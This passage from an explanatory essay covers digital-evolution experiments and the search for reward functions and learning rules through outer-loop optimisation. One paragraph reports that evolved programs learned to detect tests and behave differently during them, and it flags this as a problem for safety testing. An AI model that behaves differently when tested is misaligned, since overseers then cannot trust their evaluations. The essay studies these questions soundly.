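Drawing programs at random can find self-copiers much faster than interaction does, but only with a suitable mix of bytes. The best mix also reflects what people know about self-copiers. For example, the byte value 64 helps because it can place the two pointers exactly one program length apart. Interaction is still needed for a self-copier to spread. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction isn't an unusually powerful way to search, but they don't dispute that self-copying can begin and spread without a score.

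The designer's choice of language matters even more. In one version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and self-copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one kind of instruction, none appeared in billions of executions. The shortest self-copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write in SUBLEQ is 60 bytes long, but none appeared even in a variant that allows a 25-byte one. When they added a hand-written self-copier, it often took over, so self-copying programs can persist in these languages but seem very unlikely to arise on their own.

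Programs also can't change the language they are written in. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the interpreter, which determines what each byte does, stays fixed.

### Adding tasks and theft

Later experiments used the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) divided about half a million random 32-byte programs among 32 grids and assigned each grid a polynomial to calculate. A program that gets the right answers is more likely to interact with another program, but it still has to copy itself.

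The first successful self-copiers used their whole length for copying, and the number of tasks solved fell as they spread. A more compact kind later replaced them. It needed only a few bytes for copying, which left room to calculate, and the number of tasks solved then grew. The compact kind also took over in runs without tasks, because mutations damaged it less often, but the takeover was slower.

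Populations working on a single hard polynomial in isolation consistently failed, even when the researchers rewarded partial progress. Hard polynomials became solvable when 5% of pairings drew the partner from the whole population, which let solutions to easy tasks spread to harder ones. People had supplied the easier tasks, as in Avida, but hadn't decided which would help with which harder one.

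Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, gave each program an energy budget and an instruction for stealing energy from its partner. Every program receives 24 units per round and spends one on each instruction it runs. A thief keeps only 80% of what it takes, and the rest disappears. If copying takes 11 instructions and a theft takes 10 units, the changes in energy are as follows:

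| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program doesn't steal | +13 | +3 |
| Program steals | +21 | +11 |

A program does better by stealing energy whatever its partner does, but two programs that steal from each other end up worse off than two that don't. In standard game theory, theft should spread when partners meet at random and can't remember one another, but in these soups it became rare. Energy also determines how fast a program runs, so a pair of thieves may run too slowly to copy themselves reliably. A program that has saved energy can overwrite a thief before the thief finishes.

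The result shows that parasites like Tierra's needn't dominate a world without a score, but it depends heavily on the energy rules, which people wrote. Across other settings for the amount and efficiency of theft, the average share of thieves ranged from about 8% to 31%, depending on the amount stolen. The programs that Jha and colleagues call cooperative also harm their neighbours, since they still reproduce by overwriting them.

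### Measuring whether innovation continues

Whether any of these worlds keeps innovating depends partly on how researchers measure innovation. To use Bedau's activity statistics, a test that Channon's world Geb passed, researchers first choose which *components* to track, such as genes or species. A component gains activity for as long as it persists. According to *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, researchers then run the same model with natural selection switched off and subtract the activity that arises by chance. If a gene lasts 500 generations and genes typically last 50 without selection, the difference of 450 counts as evidence that the gene is useful. An open-ended system should keep producing new components of this kind, and its total activity should grow without limit. Tierra didn't reach the highest class on this test.

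Passing the test for unbounded activity may not show that a system is open-ended. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built a series of toy models until one showed unbounded activity. The models were so simple that Maley took their success as a sign that open-endedness must involve something more.

Whether innovation appears to continue can also depend on which components researchers count. If a world keeps combining the same 100 genes into new species, innovation continues when they count species but stopped long ago when they count genes. *TerraLingua* raises the more general objection that most definitions require researchers to choose in advance what to measure, while an open-ended system may produce kinds of novelty they didn't anticipate.

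MODES, a newer set of measures, covers several signs of open-endedness, including novelty and growing complexity. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that some of these measures make sense only in Avida. It also finds no full agreement on what open-ended evolution is. Standish's measure has the same difficulty, because someone must decide when two organisms behave alike. Researchers who remove the score from a digital world must still judge which differences matter when they decide whether the world has succeeded.

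### What natural evolution proves, and at what cost

Stanley and colleagues describe life on Earth as a single run of a single algorithm that produced all of nature. They think this algorithm may be simpler to write than its products, such as the human brain. The best argument for relying on survival is that a process without a goal has already produced human minds. On this argument, the stalls in Tierra and its successors only mean that they lack some ingredient. Stanley and colleagues concede that ideas such as competition and adaptation explain evolution well but don't show how to program it.

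The approach could work in principle and still require too much computation to be practical. In a 2020 report on forecasting AI, Ajeya Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries performed about 10⁴¹ operations. She multiplied about 10²⁵ operations per second by 10¹⁶ seconds, leaving out the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, then the largest run it knew of, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A run a thousand times larger would still fall short of Cotra's figure by a factor of 200 billion.

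A 16,000-round run of the BFF soup takes at most about nine trillion program steps, so its results are weak evidence about what evolution could do with 10⁴¹ operations. But Tierra's organisms had stopped gaining complexity long before Standish's run ended, so more time in the same world might not help.

Engineers might need far less computation than nature used to evolve intelligence, because natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence. They could breed only the organisms that solve problems well, but that would reintroduce a designer-specified objective.

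Another difficulty is that evolution on Earth may be a rare success. Standish observes that any beings who can ask about evolution must find rising complexity in their own past, however unlikely it was. If life begins on a billion planets, intelligence might evolve on half of them or on only one, but either way everyone who wonders about it lives on a planet where it did. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this problem in the 2012 paper *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* If evolution produces intelligence on only one planet in a million, the expected computation needed to repeat it rises from 10⁴¹ operations to 10⁴⁷.

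Shulman and Bostrom still found some evidence in evolution about how easily intelligence arises. Crows and octopuses evolved their problem-solving abilities independently of our ancestors, and we could have existed without these animals, so their abilities suggest that some later steps towards intelligence aren't extremely rare. The abilities are weaker evidence about earlier steps, such as the first nervous system, which these animals may share with us. Some philosophers also think that a person's own existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. This principle is disputed, but it would favour the view that intelligence evolves easily.

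A simulation would also need suitable physics. Ray thought ordinary machine code was too brittle to evolve, because almost any mutation breaks the program. So he gave Tierra only 32 instructions, comparable to the 64 codons of the genetic code, and let programs find pieces of code by matching patterns, somewhat as molecules do. His first attempt worked, and he concluded that creating life is rather easy. SUBLEQ's failure shows that it isn't easy in every language. Nobody has a general theory of which languages will work, so designers have to try them and judge the results.

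### Survivors needn't be useful or safe

Even a successful simulation would select whatever survives in it. Ray describes Tierra's organisms as "wild" algorithms that do no useful work. To make them useful, he proposed inserting ordinary software into their code and giving them processor time according to how well that software ran. This is close to Avida's approach, and it brings back a score chosen by the designer. In the Z80 soup with polynomials, the population got worse at its tasks as the first self-copiers spread, because copying helped a program more than calculating did.

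Ray also kept his organisms inside a simulated computer because he worried that self-copying programs written in real machine code might evolve into viruses that kept changing and so would be hard to eradicate. Taking over another program's processor makes an organism successful in Tierra, but doing so on a computer that people use would be an attack.

Pressure from the environment can also produce behaviour that looks odd to a designer. Cicala and colleagues made programs less likely to interact if they took many steps to solve their task. The programs evolved to distinguish the test from ordinary interactions and to run less of their code during the test. This saved energy, as the researchers had hoped, and involved no deception. But it shows that selection can make programs behave differently in tests without anyone asking for it, which would be a problem if the test were meant to check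 a program's safety.

### Standards that come from staying alive

On the *enactive* view in cognitive science, survival also gives an organism standards of its own, because it must keep itself going. Rafiee and Sutton connect this with *autopoiesis*, the process by which a living thing continually produces and maintains itself. Food and poison matter to a bacterium because food helps keep it alive and poison could kill it. Success and failure therefore arise from the way the organism is built, not from a reward function.

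This offers an answer to Goodman's puzzle about similarity. Two places can be alike in countless ways, but for a bacterium that needs sugar, only the ways that affect its sugar supply matter. Rafiee and Sutton argue that an agent's needs can determine which similarities are relevant. If they are right, a behaviour description could come from the agent's own needs instead of a designer's purpose.

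Existing digital organisms meet the enactive standard poorly. A program in Tierra doesn't maintain its own boundary, because the simulated operating system protects its memory. The energy budgets used by Jha and colleagues come closer, since a program without energy can't act. But a program that runs out stays in the soup and receives another 24 units in the next round, unless a partner overwrites it.

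Natural selection also doesn't always favour self-maintenance. Many salmon die soon after spawning, because selection favours leaving descendants even when the parent dies as a result. Evolving organisms by survival may therefore produce drives such as hunger, but it isn't guaranteed to produce the self-concern that the enactive view describes.

Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent. They mention keeping a battery charged, keeping hardware intact and retaining learned skills. A designer would have to choose among these, and an agent's needs might have little to do with ours. If the can-collecting robot's only goal were to keep its battery charged, it would have no reason to leave the charger.

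## Reward functions evolved against a fitness measure

Natural selection favours animals that leave many descendants, but animals learn from hunger, pain, pleasure and curiosity, which evolved because they tended to help the animals' ancestors reproduce. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) turned this idea into a method for designing agents. A person specifies a measure of fitness, and a program searches for a reward function that leads a learning agent to score well on it.

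### A search outside the learner

The method has two levels. At the inner level, an agent learns by trial and error from one reward function throughout its lifetime, without access to its fitness. At the outer level, a program tries many reward functions on new agents and keeps the one whose agents have the highest average fitness. New agents keep nothing that earlier agents learned, so only the reward function carries over.

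Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, state the *optimal-reward problem* in essentially this form:

r* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)], with M drawn from P and h drawn from ⟨A(r), M⟩

- A is the agent, including its learning algorithm.
- R is the set of reward functions the search can choose from.
- P is the distribution of environments, and M is one environment drawn from it.
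- h is the history of everything A observes and does in M over a lifetime of learning from r.
- F is the fitness measure, which turns a history into a number.
- E is the average over environments and over chance events within a lifetime.

The set R of reward functions always includes one that directly copies fitness, so the best function in R does at least as well as that one, and the interesting question is why it would ever do better.

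### Learning to drink when only meals count

In Singh, Lewis and Barto's first experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid. One corner has food and another has water, and their positions change between lifetimes. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step. After the agent drinks, its thirst has a 10% chance of returning at each step, and it can't eat while thirsty. Fitness rises by one for each step on which the agent isn't hungry, and drinking itself adds nothing.

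The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most for what it learns about water. In that row, being thirsty lowers the reward by 0.04 per step. A drink lasts ten steps on average, so it gains a hungry agent about 0.4 in total reward, while eating yields at least 0.51 more than staying hungry. The bottom row gives a higher reward for being thirsty, but the researchers disregard this difference because those states are rare.

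Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone penalised thirst when the agent was hungry. Fitness depended on the size of this penalty and peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some other reward functions kept agents free of thirst for much longer, but those agents ate too rarely.

An agent rewarded only for eating could in principle learn to drink, because drinking makes eating possible. But this connection is hard to discover because the food is at least five moves from the water, and after five moves there is a 41% chance that thirst has returned. A penalty for thirst gives the agent immediate feedback about drinking.

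### What a limited learner gains

With unlimited time, full information and a suitable algorithm, an agent could learn the fittest behaviour from a reward equal to fitness. Real agents have short lives and imperfect algorithms, and a different reward can compensate for these limits.

Part of the compensation is specific to the learning algorithm. The agent starts out expecting almost no reward from any action. If most steps bring a small negative reward, the actions it has tried look worse than those it hasn't, so it explores. A reward of zero for being hungry doesn't have this effect, which is probably why the best reward function with zero reward for hunger did very badly.

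In a later experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent looked for worms at the ends of three short corridors. It could see a worm only from the same square, and after each meal the next worm appeared in a different corridor. The agent's planning model used only the current observation, so it couldn't take account of which corridors the agent had just checked. The model also kept predicting food where the agent had found some before.

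| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent moved at random | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 408.7 |

The best reward gave 0.147 for eating and 0.989 × (1 − 1/c) for each action, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in the same situation. Repeating an action from ten steps ago earned 0.89, about six times the reward for eating. This bonus made the agent search the corridors systematically, which its planning model couldn't make it do.

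Rewards can also prepare an agent for opportunities that don't exist yet. In another experiment, boxes contained food only during the second half of the agent's life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions reduced the penalty for hunger from 0.05 to 0.01 when a box was half open. Agents therefore learned to open empty boxes and were ready to eat as soon as the food appeared.

On this account, drives such as curiosity and play reward behaviour that tends to be useful later, in ways a learner might not discover for itself. Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to evolutionary success. Eating and play, for example, are both only predictors of having descendants, though eating is a closer one.

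Evidence from animals and children supports the view that curiosity is built in. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating, and children explore so soon after birth that they have had little chance to learn that exploring brings food. Belikov adds that bumblebees play with small balls without any external reward.

If curiosity compensates for a learner's limits, the best curiosity reward probably depends on the agent. An agent that could remember which corridors it had checked would need a smaller bonus for trying neglected actions. This could help explain why the exploration bonuses that Ali Taïga and colleagues tested raised scores in some Atari games and lowered them in others.

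The experiments are weaker evidence that curiosity emerges without human help. The researchers included the status of the boxes in the reward functions so that a reward could encourage playing with them. In the worm experiment, they expected exploration to help and limited the reward to two ingredients, eating and neglected actions. The search found how much weight each should have.

### Inherited standards

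In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman evolved agents' standards of success in a simulated world where agents reproduced without a computed fitness score. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt that world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* because the original paper left out many settings and reported no statistical tests. Agents look for plants to eat, avoid carnivores and can hide in trees.

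Each agent inherits two neural networks. The *evaluation network* rates how good the current situation is, and its weights never change during the agent's life. The *action network* chooses moves and learns from changes in the rating. If the rating rises from 0.4 to 0.6 after a move, the agent becomes more likely to make that move in similar situations. An agent whose evaluation network rates carnivores highly will learn to approach them and probably leave few offspring.

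The new study ran each kind of agent 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps per run. The table shows how long the populations survived on average.

| Agents | Steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Adding evolution to learning extended survival by only about 60 steps, and evolution alone did worse than random movement. Two thousand steps may be too few for selection to have much effect, since Ackley and Littman reported effects that appeared only after millions. Within 2,000 steps, the form of the agents' networks mattered more than evolution. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules, populations survived for 1,149 steps with learning alone and 1,277 with both.

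One long-run effect was *shielding*. Once agents are born with good behaviour, a faulty evaluation network does them little harm, so selection stops correcting it. The network can then deteriorate over generations, and the agents would learn the wrong things if a change in the world forced them to adapt.

The best reward function can also change as a population evolves. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a reward *aligned* with evolution if maximising it also maximises fitness. When many agents learn together, each one's fitness depends on what the others do, so the aligned reward keeps changing.

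### Searching for curiosity programs

Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, applied an outer search to curiosity itself. People had designed earlier curiosity rewards by hand, including prediction error and random network distillation. Here a program assembled candidates from up to seven operations, such as neural networks, memory buffers and comparisons with similar past observations. The search worked as follows:

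1. The program discarded duplicates and candidates that couldn't learn anything from data, which left about 52,000.
2. It used each candidate to reward an agent in a small grid world, and scored the candidate by how many different squares the agent visited.
3. It predicted from a candidate's operations how well it would do, tried the most promising ones first, and stopped unpromising runs early.

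The search tested 26,000 candidates in 13 days of GPU time. Without shortcuts, testing tens of thousands of candidates in the most computationally demanding environments would have taken decades of processor time.

The winning program, which the researchers named FAST, used only five operations. It trains a network to predict the agent's action from the observation that follows it, so the network learns what the agent tends to do in each kind of situation. The agent gets a large reward when the prediction changes sharply from one observation to the next. For example, it would get a larger reward for moving from a corridor, where it usually goes forward, to a junction, where it usually turns, than for taking another step along the corridor. Of the 16 best programs, 13 were variants of FAST.

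The researchers then tried the 16 programs on other tasks, using a formula that started with curiosity alone and gradually shifted towards the task's own reward. The table shows the range around the average reward per episode for two simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" and a one-legged "hopper".

| Source of curiosity reward | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random numbers | −95 to −40 | 319 to 525 |
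| Programs found by the search | 68 to 80 | 589 to 651 |
| Methods designed by people | 67 to 99 | 628 to 693 |

The programs transferred impressively, given that the search had used only the grid world. They clearly beat the constant and random rewards, but two trials per program are too few to show that they are as good as the human designs.

The search's fitness measure was a definition of exploration written by people. Counting visited squares is easy in a grid world but much harder for an ant with many joints, so it was useful to find programs that explore without counting. But the search could find only programs that could be written in its language, which Alet and colleagues based on published curiosity methods. They left out several families, including rewards for learning progress and agents that set their own goals.

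### Learned rewards and learning rules

Trying reward functions one by one is expensive, because each test takes at least one lifetime. A single lifetime for each of the 3,240 functions in the hunger experiment already adds up to 243 million steps. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, instead made the reward function a neural network and improved it gradually:

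1. The program creates an agent with random weights and draws a task.
2. The agent learns only from the network's reward. The network can take the agent's whole history into account.
3. The program estimates how a small change to the reward network would have altered the agent's learning, and so the total extrinsic reward over its lifetime. It adjusts the network to raise that total.

Tracing the effect through a whole lifetime would take too much computation, so the program follows a limited number of learning steps and uses a second network to estimate the rest.

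In one test, an agent had 200 episodes to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place within each lifetime but moved between lifetimes. If the agent spent 20 episodes searching and reached the goal in the other 180, a lifetime total would credit the search that made those successes possible, which scoring each episode separately would not. The learned rewards encouraged agents to explore uncertain places and then use what they had found, although nobody had written a bonus for novelty.

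The learned rewards also helped agents that had different learning algorithms or different sets of actions, and they still worked when the environment's behavior changed. Trained policies transferred less well. A reward specifies what to achieve, so a new agent can find its own way to do it. However, Zheng and colleagues ran these experiments in small grid worlds and present them as proofs of concept.

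A later paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), left the reward unchanged and searched for the *learning rule*, the procedure that changes an agent's behaviour in response to reward. The paper described it as an open question whether a program could discover alternatives to basic ideas that researchers had developed over many years, such as estimating future reward.

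The project page *disco rl* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a program learned a rule from the experience of a population of agents in many environments. The rule makes agents predict features of what is coming, including large rewards and how varied their own future actions will be, though people hadn't specified what these predictions should mean.

According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a rule called Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, averaged over the middle half of the results, and beat earlier human-designed rules. It also worked on sets of games that weren't used to discover it, including Crafter and NetHack. A second search in more varied environments produced a stronger rule, Disco103. This is the best evidence so far that an outer search can improve on human design at scale, but the games' own scores still determined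 what counted as better learning.

### Has the human choice gone?

In all the methods with a computed fitness measure, people no longer write the reward that the agent learns from, but they still choose the fitness measure, the environments and which reward functions the search can express.

The designer of the can-collecting robot still has to decide how heavily to penalise a rescue. Suppose the designer defines fitness as the number of cans collected. A robot collects more cans if it searches until its battery dies, so the outer search will favour rewards that lead to flat batteries. To prevent this, the designer has to include a penalty for rescues in the fitness measure, which requires the same judgement as choosing the −3 in the original reward.

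*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes a similar regress in biology. Some theories explain an animal's rewards by the internal conditions its body maintains, such as a certain temperature, but rely on evolution to explain why the body maintains them. In an engineered search, unlike in nature, the regress leads to a fitness measure that somebody chose.

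The Habitats system evolves rewards in a fixed world without an outside fitness measure, but people still chose the rule that decides which rewards survive.

If the aim is to save human work, a single broad fitness measure has an advantage, because it is far less to specify than thousands of tasks. Singh, Lewis and Barto measured fitness only by counting steps without hunger, and their search still produced a suitable penalty for thirst. A designer setting that penalty by hand could easily have missed the narrow range that worked.

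However, much of the specification is in the environments. Using steps without hunger as the fitness measure led to a penalty for thirst only because the designers had built a world in which thirst prevents eating. A broad fitness measure needs an equally broad set of environments, and somebody has to build or select them. If every training office has its cans beside the printer, the search may produce a reward function that rewards the robot for being near printers. The improvement from Disco57 to Disco103 also suggests that the choice of environments matters a great deal.

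An error in the fitness measure also affects every reward the search produces, whereas an error in one of a thousand tasks may affect only that task. It may also be harder to notice, because a reward stored in a neural network is much more difficult to inspect than the four numbers in the hunger experiment.

Even a correct fitness measure doesn't ensure that agents will pursue fitness when conditions change. Suppose worms started to reappear in the same place after every meal. The agent with the best reward function from the worm experiment could stay there and keep eating, but it would get a reward of at most about 0.15 per step, compared with about 0.9 for wandering between places it hadn't visited recently. It would keep wandering and eat less than it could until someone noticed the change and ran the outer search again.
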